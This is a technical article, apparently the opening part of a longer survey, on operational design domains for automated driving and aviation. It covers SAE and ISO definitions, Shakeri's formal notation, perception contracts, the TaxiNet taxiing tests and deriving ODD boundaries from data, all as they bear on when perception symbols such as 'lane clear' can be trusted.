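# Operational design domains and the meaning of perception symbols

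## What an operational design domain is and how it is written down

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers have designed an automated system to work in. The term is used mainly in automated driving. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace in daylight has a small ODD, while a robotaxi that serves a whole city, at night and in the rain, has a larger one. The manufacturer vouches for the vehicle's driving only inside the ODD. Outside it, a vehicle that drives without supervision has to hand over to a person or stop safely. Developers base their test plans on the ODD, and insurers, regulators and city councils can consult it to learn which conditions a vehicle is designed to handle.

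The ODD also has a less familiar job. It marks out where the software's own descriptions of the road are supposed to be true.

An automated car senses the road through cameras, radar and laser scanners. Neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of recorded scenes, interpret much of the sensor data in a process called learned perception. A network may produce boxes around objects, distances and confidence scores. The software commonly reduces these outputs to short discrete statements called perception symbols, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "light is red", which later components treat as facts.

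A car built for motorways might have a perception symbol "lane clear", which means that nothing blocks the car's lane for the next 150 m. A verifier is a tool or a proof that checks the car's behaviour against a formal specification written in such symbols. Suppose the car never drives faster than 30 m/s (108 km/h), begins to brake within one second of "lane clear" ceasing to be true, and then slows by 6 m/s every second. It travels at most 30 m before braking and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m while braking, so it stops within 105 m. Since this is less than 150 m, the verifier can prove that the car never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane.

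The proof is sound, but it is about symbols. It applies to the actual road only if "lane clear" is true whenever the software outputs it, and the arithmetic doesn't show that. Engineers do not expect the symbol to be true in all conditions. In thick fog, for example, no camera can capture 150 m of road. Someone therefore has to write down the conditions under which the symbol should be true, precisely enough to check, and the standards for ODDs are where to look for a way to do this.

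### The SAE definition

Nearly every later text starts from the definition in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known by its number, J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Restrictions of environment, geography and time of day all count, and so does the required presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. The list is open-ended. (The first version of J3016 used the phrase "driving mode" instead, which SAE International later dropped as imprecise.)

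One of SAE International's examples is a driverless vehicle for a military base, limited to daylight and a maximum of 25 mph. Another is a lorry that runs only by day, collecting parts at a fenced-off sea port and taking them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

The word "designed" in the definition matters because an ODD records what the manufacturer intends. SAE International notes that an ODD's limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but adds in a footnote that they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk management. A limit in an ODD therefore does not necessarily mark the point where perception starts to fail. Similarly, when a condition lies inside the ODD, the manufacturer is claiming that the system can handle it, and the reliability of that claim depends on evidence kept outside the ODD.

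J3016 defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. A human driver supervises at both levels. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while a person stands ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also performs the fallback, so it can reach a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system does the same without any ODD limits. Levels 1 to 4 all have an ODD, but SAE International describes only features at Level 3 and above as designed to monitor and enforce its limits while engaged, and not to start outside them, so at Levels 1 and 2 the driver has to monitor the limits.

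Level and ODD are independent of each other. The motorway car could be a Level 3 or a Level 4 feature with the same ODD. SAE International calls the pair a "usage specification" and holds that an accurate description of a feature must give both. Airport people movers on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their ODD is so simple, while a Level 3 feature for open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, make the same complaint about everyday use of the levels, since one Level 4 vehicle may be able to drive at night and another may not, and the level alone doesn't distinguish them.

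A feature has exactly one ODD, however many conditions it includes, and works as designed only when all of them hold. However, the feature may keep operating through a brief lapse in one of them. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the car relies on its digital map and the vehicle in front until they reappear. When the lines later vanish for longer, the system prompts the person to take over. SAE International does not count the first lapse as an ODD exit, reasoning that the automated driving system itself determines when a change in conditions calls for the fallback. This is practical, since a feature that stopped working at every patch of worn paint would be useless. But it also means that the system must judge whether the lane lines are clear enough while having trouble detecting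 them.

The 2021 edition is still current. SAE International wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. ISO lists its version as "to be revised" and in August 2023 opened a project to replace it, so the wording of the definition above may soon change.

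### The ISO list of attributes

SAE International deliberately left out a detailed list of the conditions an ODD can refer to. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a taxonomy of these conditions and for the format developers use to write an ODD. Each condition is an attribute, and the attributes form a tree with three main branches.

| Branch | What belongs to it | Sample attributes |
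|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed location | Road type, curve radius, lane markings (clear, blurred, temporary or none), signs, junctions, school zones |
| Environmental conditions | Weather and atmosphere, including data connections | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other traffic, pedestrians, the vehicle itself |

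An element belongs to the first branch, scenery, if its position is fixed, even if its state changes. A drawbridge is scenery although it opens and closes, and so is a street whose direction of traffic reverses in the evening. The motorway car's operational design domain includes all three branches. Road type is scenery, daylight and visibility are environmental conditions, and pedestrians and the car's own speed are dynamic elements.

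A developer writes an ODD by going through the tree and marking what the system can and cannot handle. ISO's definition format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional entries. Inheritance keeps the ODD short, because including an attribute also includes everything beneath it in the tree. A developer who enters "rainfall" with no further detail is therefore claiming that the car can handle a cloudburst. If it can handle only light rain, ISO advises going down a level and writing the limit, which in its example is less than 2.5 mm per hour. Similarly, naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes something.

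Conditional entries make the limits on one attribute depend on another. In ISO's example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only up to 40 km/h in rain. Boundaries can also involve time, as in an ODD that allows heavy rain for up to two minutes. The manufacturer chooses where the boundaries lie, but ISO requires whoever specifies an attribute to provide an objective measurement for it. If the tree lacks an attribute someone needs, ISO allows them to add it with a justification.

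ISO is frank about the limits of all this. In practice, it concedes, no ODD definition will be exhaustive enough to cover everything that can occur where the vehicle is deployed. It separates the ODD from three neighbouring ideas, and two of them matter for the motorway car. The operational domain is a set of operating conditions as such, with no particular vehicle attached. The current operational domain is the set of conditions that exists at present in the immediate vicinity of the automated driving system. To be inside the ODD is for the current operational domain to satisfy the ODD's conditions. (The remaining term, target operational domain, refers to the conditions in which somebody expects to deploy the system, such as the streets of a city that is buying a shuttle service.)

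ISO mostly leaves open how the vehicle is to carry out that comparison. The draft it circulated for voting in 2022, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), excludes the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes from its scope, and the final text of August 2023 repeats the exclusion word for word. Both versions still contain a clause on monitoring. The draft required that the driving system "shall perceive" its operating environment and be aware of the attributes' values in near real time. The final version changed this to "will perceive". In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "will" does not, so ISO turned an obligation into a description, which fits the scope statement better.

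Yet the final version also added an obligation to the same clause: the driving system or a human dispatcher "shall be able to compare" the defined ODD with the current operational domain. The draft had mentioned that comparison only as the purpose of perceiving the environment. Both versions require developers to define the attributes so that the system can determine whether it is still inside the ODD. ISO adds that monitoring must forecast an approaching boundary sufficiently far in advance. A developer who follows ISO 34503 must therefore ensure that somebody or something can make the comparison, but the standard sets no requirements for how the compared values are obtained or how accurate they must be. Any legal duty to recognise the boundary would have to take those requirements from elsewhere.

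### PAS 1883, OpenODD and a shorter code

In 2020, the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a taxonomy of ODD attributes. ISO 34503 uses that taxonomy and adds a high-level definition format, according to the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), a non-profit whose members include carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. ASAM's own contribution is OpenODD, a language meant to make an ODD readable by both machines and people. A test engineer could then use a program to check whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, or a data scientist could compute how much of the ODD a library of scenarios covers.

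OpenODD separates the language from the list of attributes, which it takes from an external source. The list can never be complete, because the world is open-ended, but the separation lets ASAM ask for descriptions that are complete relative to a given list. In such a description, every attribute on the list has a value range with a sharp boundary between inside and outside the ODD. The needs ASAM collected from prospective users include a development engineer's wish for clear criteria to detect at run time that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD. The OpenODD text that ASAM has released is a concept paper with some chapters unfinished. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, still described the committee as working on the language.

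All of these are too detailed for many purposes. Betz and colleagues cut ISO's tree down so that journalists and regulators could use it to compare vehicles. They kept five categories, which are country, road users, road types, environmental conditions and speed, and added a slot for special requirements. Each gets a letter or a number. Their sample entry for a motorway system covers motorways in the United States, including slip roads and construction sites, at under 60 km/h. It allows any road user in mixed traffic, by day and night, in dry and wet conditions but without ice, snow or fog.

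Suppose the designers of the motorway car fill in this form after settling on five conditions: motorway, daylight, no pedestrians, visibility of at least 150 m, and speed up to 30 m/s. The maximum speed is 108 km/h, which falls in the band that ends at 130, and there is a code for daylight only. But the form also requires them to state whether the car drives on dry roads only, on wet ones, or on ice and snow, and whether "motorway" includes construction sites, which the five conditions don't specify. The notation has to define whether a condition the ODD doesn't mention is allowed or excluded.

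### Shakeri's formal version

Ali Shakeri, of the German Aerospace Center, thinks the standards leave the ODD vaguely defined. SAE International's definition depends on the terms "operating condition" and "restriction" without defining them, and it does not relate the ODD to the wider operational domain. Later writers added their own terms, such as "situation", "facts" and "operational world model", which made the definitions even less clear. Shakeri proposes defining the terms using a few mathematical components.

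The first piece is the attribute, which has a data type that defines the set of values it can take. For example, road type might have the data type {motorway, regional, rural}, presence of a pedestrian is true or false, and speed is a real number.

An interpretation then gives each attribute a value at a certain time and place. Formally it is a function

I : Attributes × Time × Space → Values

so that I(road type)(t, x, y) = motorway means that the road at position (x, y) and time t is a motorway. The value always has to come from the attribute's own data type.

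A statement compares an attribute with a value using =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. For example, "road type = motorway" and "speed < 60 km/h" are statements. Given an interpretation, a time and a place, every statement is either true or false. Some comparisons make no sense for some attributes, such as "road type > motorway", and the specifier has to rule those out.

An ODD specification is a statement, or several joined by "and", with negation allowed anywhere. It is true when the whole expression comes out true. With these pieces in hand the definitions fall into place:

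- The operational domain is the set of all combinations of attribute values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, where each D is the data type of one attribute.
- The current operational domain is the single combination that the interpretation yields for the vehicle's present time and position.
- The ODD is the set of those combinations for which the specification is true.
- ODD monitoring is the evaluation of the specification on the current operational domain. If it comes out true, the vehicle is inside.

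With only road type (three values) and pedestrian presence (two values), the operational domain has 3 × 2 = 6 members. A specification that requires a motorway and no pedestrians selects one of the six. Adding a continuous quantity such as speed makes the operational domain infinite, but the specification is still only a few lines long. Shakeri therefore insists on distinguishing the ODD, which is a possibly infinite set, from its specification, which is the short text that defines it. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

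This construction also explains why Shakeri objects to ISO and the British Standards Institution calling their lists of attributes an "ODD taxonomy". An ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever an engineer swaps a sensor or alters the design. The lists do not change with the system, because attributes such as rainfall and road type are features of the world, so they are taxonomies of the operational domain instead.

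ISO defines the terms separately, and a developer who calls the tree by the wrong name can still fill it in correctly, so the objection to the name may be only a quibble. But the text of ISO 34503 is inconsistent about how the terms relate. Within one short clause, it says that the target operational domain will often be a superset of the ODD, then that the ODD can generally be expected to be the superset, and finally that either may be. The first statement can be read as describing how deployment tends to go and the second as a requirement on it, but readers have to work this out for themselves. Shakeri's example of harm is that, at the time of writing, methods existed for generating test scenarios from an ODD but not from the attributes of the operational domain. Engineers therefore had tools for testing a car against conditions its makers had thought to include, but none for the conditions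 around them. If the name contributed to that gap, the mistake was not trivial, though Shakeri asserts the link more than demonstrates it.

Formal notation also helps expose differences between what a specification says in prose and what it says formally, as Shakeri's worked example unintentionally shows. The prose restricts the system to motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", up to a speed of 60 km/h. The formal version requires "speed < 60 km/h", so a car driving at exactly 60 satisfies the prose but violates the formula. The change to the pedestrian condition is more serious. The prose requires that pedestrians be prohibited, but the formula requires that none be present, because its attribute is true whenever there is a pedestrian on the road. A map can record that the law bans pedestrians from a motorway, but only observation can establish that there are none, since stranded drivers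 do get out of their cars.

By convention, an ODD specification that leaves out an attribute also allows every value of it, which Shakeri calls the permissive assumption. For example, a system whose specification has no entry for road type may drive on any type of road. Shakeri leaves more restrictive conventions to the designers of specification languages.

None of the motorway car's five conditions concerns snow, so under the permissive reading the car is inside its ODD on a bright winter day with a long view ahead and packed snow on the carriageway. "Lane clear" may be true there. But if the snow cuts the braking from 6 to 2 m/s², the car needs 30 + 30²/(2 × 2) = 255 m to stop, and the verifier's proof, which relied on 105 m, no longer applies. The ODD has to support every assumption in the proof, including those unrelated to perception.

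### The motorway car, evaluated

In Shakeri's notation the car's specification is a conjunction of five statements:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (light = day) ∧ (pedestrian = false) ∧ (visibility ≥ 150 m) ∧ (speed ≤ 30 m/s)

Shakeri defines the current operational domain at a single point, the vehicle's own coordinates, but "lane clear" concerns the next 150 m. Checking only that point would miss a pedestrian 100 m ahead. The simpler solution is to make the pedestrian attribute refer to the whole stretch, as in "a pedestrian on the road within 150 m ahead". Otherwise, the monitor has to evaluate the statement at every point along the stretch, which Shakeri's notation permits because an interpretation covers all places, not only the vehicle's own.

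Now consider the same car on the same road at two moments, twenty minutes apart, with a fog bank drifting in between them.

| Attribute | Condition | 14:00, clear air | 14:20, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorway | motorway (holds) | motorway (holds) |
| Light | day | day (holds) | day (holds) |
| Pedestrian within 150 m ahead | none | none (holds) | none (holds) |
| Visibility | at least 150 m | 400 m (holds) | 90 m (fails) |
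| Speed | at most 30 m/s | 27 m/s (holds) | 20 m/s (holds) |

At 14:00 all five statements are true, so the specification is true and the car is inside its ODD. At 14:20 one of them is false. Because the specification is a conjunction, it is now false too, and the car is outside its ODD.

The car has slowed down in the fog, as a sensible driver would, and this does not help. At 20 m/s it needs 20 m plus 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 m to stop, about 53 m altogether, comfortably less than the 90 m it can see. One might think the ODD too strict, then, and want a conditional entry like ISO's rule for speed in the rain: visibility may fall below 150 m provided that the car drives slowly enough. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, although negation and "and" already suffice for this kind, because "if the visibility is low, the speed is low" amounts to "it is not the case that the visibility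 is low and the speed is not". (A limit such as two minutes of heavy rain is beyond the notation, which evaluates one moment at a time.)

But the symbol would still not work under the looser entry. "Lane clear" means that 150 m of lane are free, and with 90 m of visibility a camera cannot see the last 60 m. To operate in fog, the designers would need a different symbol with a shorter reach and a new proof based on it. This ODD includes the visibility condition because of what "lane clear" means, so engineers cannot relax the condition without changing the meaning too. Meeting all five conditions also does not guarantee that the network will be right, since an input can be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data) even on a clear day on a motorway.

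The table was easy to evaluate because it already contained the values, such as "90 m" for visibility. On the road, something has to produce these values, and Shakeri does not specify what. An interpretation is any function that assigns values of the right type. Shakeri gives two interpretations of the pedestrian attribute at the same place, one for each answer, and the formalism does not mark either as correct.

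The term "current operational domain" is used in two ways. ISO defines it as the set of conditions that exists around the vehicle. In Shakeri's definition of monitoring, the current operational domain "measured by an AV's sensors" must satisfy the specification. The two coincide if the sensors are right. But suppose that at 14:20 the car's software estimates the visibility at 200 m when it is 90 m. The specification is false under the interpretation that matches the world, but all five statements hold under the one the car has computed, so the monitor returns "inside" without making a logical error.

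Shakeri acknowledges the gap and lists measurement among the open problems because techniques are largely unstandardised and do not yet deal with measurement error. There is not even agreement on whether to treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius. Some attributes may have no sensor at all, and Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle that cannot detect smoke.

For the motorway car, the five attributes differ a good deal in this respect. The car can determine whether it is daylight from a clock and an almanac, and its speed from its wheels. To check "no pedestrian within 150 m ahead", though, it needs something that detects pedestrians on the road, and the obvious candidate is the camera and network that already produce "lane clear".

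## What the domain promises about a perception symbol

The verifier's proof for the motorway car needs a link between the output "lane clear" and a lane that really is clear. If the ODD supplies that link, it does so through a conditional:

For every situation in the ODD, if the software outputs "lane clear", then nothing blocks the next 150 m of the car's lane.

The conditional requires the lane to be clear whenever the software outputs "lane clear", but it doesn't require the software to output "lane clear" whenever the lane is clear. If the software fails to output the symbol on an empty road, the car brakes unnecessarily, which may surprise the driver behind, but it doesn't hit anything in its lane. A module that never output the symbol would satisfy the conditional, but the car would never drive. Developers therefore also need a requirement on how often the software outputs the symbol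 when the lane is clear, although the proof doesn't use this requirement.

The strict form of the promise allows no exceptions. Tests alone cannot establish it for a neural network, because an ODD with continuous attributes contains infinitely many situations and tests can cover only finitely many. In the statistical form, the developer promises only that the error rate inside the ODD stays below a stated bound.

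It matters a good deal which error rate that is. Suppose the software processes ten frames a second and wrongly outputs "lane clear" in one frame per million, or about once in 28 hours of driving. If something blocks the lane in only 100 of those million frames, the same software has missed the obstacle in 1% of the frames that contained one.

A proof can assume the strict form and use it like any other fact, but the statistical form gives only a probabilistic guarantee. If the chance of a wrong symbol is at most ε in each frame, the chance of at least one wrong symbol in n frames is at most nε, whether or not the errors are independent. At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving is 36,000 frames, so if ε is one in a million, the proof covers the whole hour with a probability of at least 96.4%. This figure underestimates safety, since one wrong frame rarely causes a collision, but a proof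 that treats the symbol as a fact doesn't cover what happens after a wrong one.

The rate is also an average over some mix of driving, and an ODD doesn't specify the mix. In Shakeri's formal version, an ODD is a set of combinations of conditions, with no record of how often each occurs. An overall rate of one in a million could come from errors spread evenly over all driving, or from a rate of one in a thousand during the thousandth of driving that faces a low sun. In the second case, someone who drives west every evening would face the higher rate far more often than average. In *Defining the operating environment*, practical guidance from the University of York, Hawkins relays a proposal that would help: an ODD should also describe the expected distribution of rare elements, such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

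### Whether an ODD really makes this promise

None of the standards states that a perception symbol is true whenever the system is inside its ODD. SAE International defines an ODD by the conditions in which a system is designed to function, and a system can function without true symbols. A car whose radar triggers the brakes independently might drive safely in conditions where the camera's "lane clear" is often wrong. Conversely, on packed snow the symbol can be true even when the car can't stop in time. Treating the ODD as the scope within which a symbol is true is therefore an interpretation, and anyone who relies on it needs to justify it.

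Part of the argument comes from how developers choose the limits. Hawkins would limit an ODD when the vehicle cannot act reliably, for example because water or ice lengthens its stopping distance, or when its sensors or perception algorithms cannot understand the environment as well as required. If bright sunlight at oblique angles degrades the cameras, Hawkins wants the ODD to include lighting. Such a limit marks where perception outputs are supposed to be true. But not every limit is of this kind, as SAE International acknowledges in its footnote on business considerations.

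Whether an ODD commits the manufacturer to a perception symbol depends on the safety argument. If a manufacturer vouches for the car inside its ODD and supports this with a proof about "lane clear", it is committed to the symbol being correct everywhere in the ODD, because the proof no longer applies wherever the symbol is wrong. It makes no such commitment if it relies on the radar instead. The interpretation is therefore sound for a given symbol in a given safety argument, but should not be applied to every output of every car with an ODD.

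### Perception contracts

Mitra, Hsieh, Astorga and colleagues have developed a way to put the conditional into a proof, which they call a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it for a vehicle with a state x (its position, orientation and speed) in an environment e (such as the light and the weather). The perception pipeline is a function o that turns the two into an output o(x, e). A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of outputs that the pipeline may produce there. It has to meet two conditions over a chosen set of environments Ẽ:

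1. Conformance: for every relevant state x and every environment e in Ẽ, the output o(x, e) lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: if the controller receives arbitrary outputs from M(x) in place of the real ones, the vehicle still meets its safety requirement.

The set Ẽ serves as the ODD, and conformance is the strict conditional. For the motorway car, the relevant state is the distance d to the nearest obstacle in the lane. The contract allows only "not clear" when d is below 150 m, and either output when d is 150 m or more, because failing to output "lane clear" is harmless.

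If both conditions hold, the real vehicle meets the requirement. The vehicle starts in a state that the analysis covers. By conformance, its pipeline produces an output in M(x), so its next state is one that the analysis computed for M. The same reasoning applies to every later step, and by correctness all the computed states are safe.

The reasoning appears circular, because conformance has to hold in every state the vehicle reaches, and the analysis determines those states. Li and colleagues reply that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with, and that the resulting contract can then be used to prove something much stronger.

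A looser contract is easier for the pipeline to satisfy, but safety may no longer follow from it because the controller can receive worse outputs. The motorway car's contract can be loosened somewhat because the car can stop within 105 m. The proof still works if the software wrongly outputs "lane clear" for obstacles between 105 and 150 m away. Păsăreanu and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues compare with their own, start from the safety requirement and derive the weakest assumption about perception that it permits, without looking at the actual network.

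### A contract for landing an aircraft

Li and colleagues built a contract for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, a method meant for airports without expensive instrument landing systems. The aircraft descends at 10 m/s along a 3° slope, from 2.3 km out and 120 m up. A neural network finds key points of the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay inside a sequence of boxes in the air that shrink towards the touchdown point, and it has to abandon the approach if it leaves them.

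The environment has two attributes, ambient light and the sun's angle to the runway. Ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale. The angle of the sun, which is simulated by a spotlight, ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The aircraft can land safely at the reference point, where the light is 1.0 and the angle is zero.

The first step is to settle the permitted estimation error. In each state, M(x) is a ball of allowed estimates whose centre and radius both depend on the state, so there is no single figure for the error. Li and colleagues fitted the centre to samples of true and estimated positions, and then fitted the radius so that a target share of the samples fell inside the ball. The target was 90%, plus one percentage point for sampling error. They chose the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true one:

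n = −ln δ / (2ε²) = ln 1000 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

Here ε is the margin of one percentage point and δ = 0.001 is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. They rounded up to 40,000. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract that someone fixed before drawing the samples, whereas these samples also shaped the contract.)

The second step is to find the environments in which such a contract is good enough. An algorithm computes every state the aircraft could reach if each estimate lay anywhere in its ball. If some of those states are outside the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards environments where the estimates are far from the truth, and fits a new contract to what remains. After 12 rounds, all the reachable states were inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the samples conformed to the contract.

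The surviving environments form an irregular set. It excludes much of the region with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also excludes a patch with almost ideal ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) at sun angles between 0.25 and 0.4, because glare washes out the runway's key points. At the same sun angles, much dimmer ambient light (0.4 to 0.6) remains in the set because the sun makes up for it. One range for light and another for sun angle could not describe this set, so a developer would need quite a few of ISO's conditional entries.

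The third step is a conclusion about the closed loop of aircraft, controller and perception. If the pipeline conforms to the contract, the aircraft stays in the boxes from every starting position and in every environment of the surviving set. Li and colleagues also ran 30 random landings in the surviving environments, and all stayed in the boxes. Eight of ten landings in the discarded environments did not. When they allowed a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm found a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed. The result therefore depends on where the approach starts as well as on the light.

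These numbers show the gap between the strict and statistical forms. In the 30 successful landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates conformed, or 98.6%. That leaves about 14 non-conforming estimates per landing on average, but the theorem assumes there are none. One landing left the computed set of reachable states, which would have been impossible with a conforming pipeline. The proof is correct, but its assumption is false for the tested pipeline, so the confidence that these landings are safe comes from the simulations. For a racing drone with a more sensitive pipeline, Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70%. All 20 simulated flights inside the surviving set were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

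They also point out that the measured conformance carries over to real use only if conditions there follow the same distribution as the samples. Contracts are also hard to use in operation, because they map the true state to the possible outputs, and a vehicle in operation has only the outputs. Other researchers work from the output back to the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a map from a perceived value to its likely error, so that the controller can compensate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses the preimage of a contract, which is the set of true states that could have produced a given observation.

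### TaxiNet and the two ways the promise fails

An ODD can include situations in which the symbol is wrong, because someone set a limit too generously. Tightening the limit fixes that. The symbol can also be wrong because of a condition that no attribute covers, and then no limit on the existing attributes separates the situations where the symbol is right from those where it is wrong. A 2020 experiment has examples of both.

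TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing built to steer an aircraft along a runway, as part of a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a hand-written controller steered using these two numbers. Another component could easily turn the numbers into a symbol such as "within 1.5 m of the centreline". Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). Boeing gave the testers at Berkeley the network without telling them which images it had learned from, so they couldn't target known gaps in those images.

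The testers varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the cloud type (six options, from clear to stormy), the amount of rain, and the starting position and heading. The aircraft started up to 8 m to the side of the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway, and at an angle of up to 30°. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline, and then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. The testers regarded all of this as TaxiNet's normal operating regime, so it was in effect an ODD.

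In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. Fremont and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with the true values and reran the failed cases. Every one succeeded, so all the failures came from perception rather than the controller. The percentages depend on the test mix, which included many awkward starts, so they don't predict how often TaxiNet would have failed at an airport.

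TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline early in the morning, which the testers blamed on dim light. Time of day was one of the domain's attributes, but its range was too wide. Starting the range at 9 am, for example, would have excluded most of these cases.

The afternoon results were harder to explain. At 2 pm TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky than under dark stratus clouds, while at 8 am it did better under a clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, since TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the testers compared images, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and then moves across it, and that clouds make the shadow much fainter. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

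The test had no "shadow" attribute. A developer could exclude clear afternoons instead, but that would also exclude times when the shadow does no harm, and the rule would be wrong for a runway that points in another direction. The third problem was similar. TaxiNet veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the markings. "Distance along the runway" was an attribute, so a developer could have excluded that stretch, which would have been correct at this airport but no help at one where the crossing is somewhere else.

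Hawkins warns that if an ODD omits an important condition, the people who assure the system may never consider it. He recommends starting with a coarse description and adding detail where tests or experience show that it matters, which is roughly how the testers found the shadow.

A developer can also leave the ODD unchanged and improve the network. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is actually accurate enough, and the conditional holds when this set includes every input the ODD can produce. Fremont and colleagues tried to widen TaxiNet's scope by retraining the network on the same number of images, chosen differently.

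| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random images from the full range of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same, with more evenly spread sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there and did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. The testers also tried adding images of the crossing to an existing training set, which lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that Boeing never meant to deploy the prototype.

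### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in a project, before anyone knows how the system performs. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it afterwards from recorded operation. Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and each point gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into a single score for any condition x:

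α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at x, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers choose what share of valid conditions they can accept excluding by mistake, then use held-back records to set the threshold to match. Points with close neighbours get wide bells, which bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. If the developers also have records known to be outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the bells that contribute most at those records until each record scores below a set limit.

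Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an experimental system that prevents collisions between aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The correct ODD was known, so they could compare the results with it. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, with a million test points for each. At any threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, the method classified only 59% of the valid test points as inside for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded flights did not cover large regions of the true ODD, and the method leaves such regions out.

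Leaving a region without data outside the derived ODD is a sensible default, but it reflects a lack of evidence, and the region may be safe. Simpler methods err in the dangerous direction by including regions without evidence. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, also covers any hole in the data. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data as a test, the hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of the points from it. Their method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied the region's records as examples of what lies outside. More attributes make the task harder. In an artificial example with five dimensions and sparse data, the derived region at a fixed threshold overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the standard setting for the width of the bells, and by up to 59% with another setting.

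The more serious limitation is that the derived ODD shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe, as Christensen and colleagues state. Unsafe conditions that occur in the records stay inside the ODD. If the motorway car had recorded a thousand hours of low sun, with "lane clear" wrong in many of them, low sun would still be well inside it.

To obtain a boundary for a symbol, a developer would have to sort the records by whether the symbol was right and enter those where it was wrong as examples of what lies outside. The method requires that no combination of attribute values appear both inside and outside, so the developer must resolve any such conflicts beforehand. For a symbol, these conflicts would be the most informative part of the data. If "lane clear" is right in one record and wrong in another with identical attribute values, either the error is random or the attributes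 omit something that matters, as TaxiNet's attributes omitted the shadow.

### One domain for the vehicle and one for the network

An ODD for a whole vehicle has no obvious place for an entry such as "the aircraft's shadow is not in the picture". Aviation regulators have a separate level for such entries. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain". Confusingly, this term means roughly what SAE International calls an ODD, not the wider set of everything the world may contain. EASA reserves "ODD" for the AI/ML constituent, which is the part of the system that contains a learned model and the processing immediately before and after it. The software that produces "lane clear" would be such a constituent.

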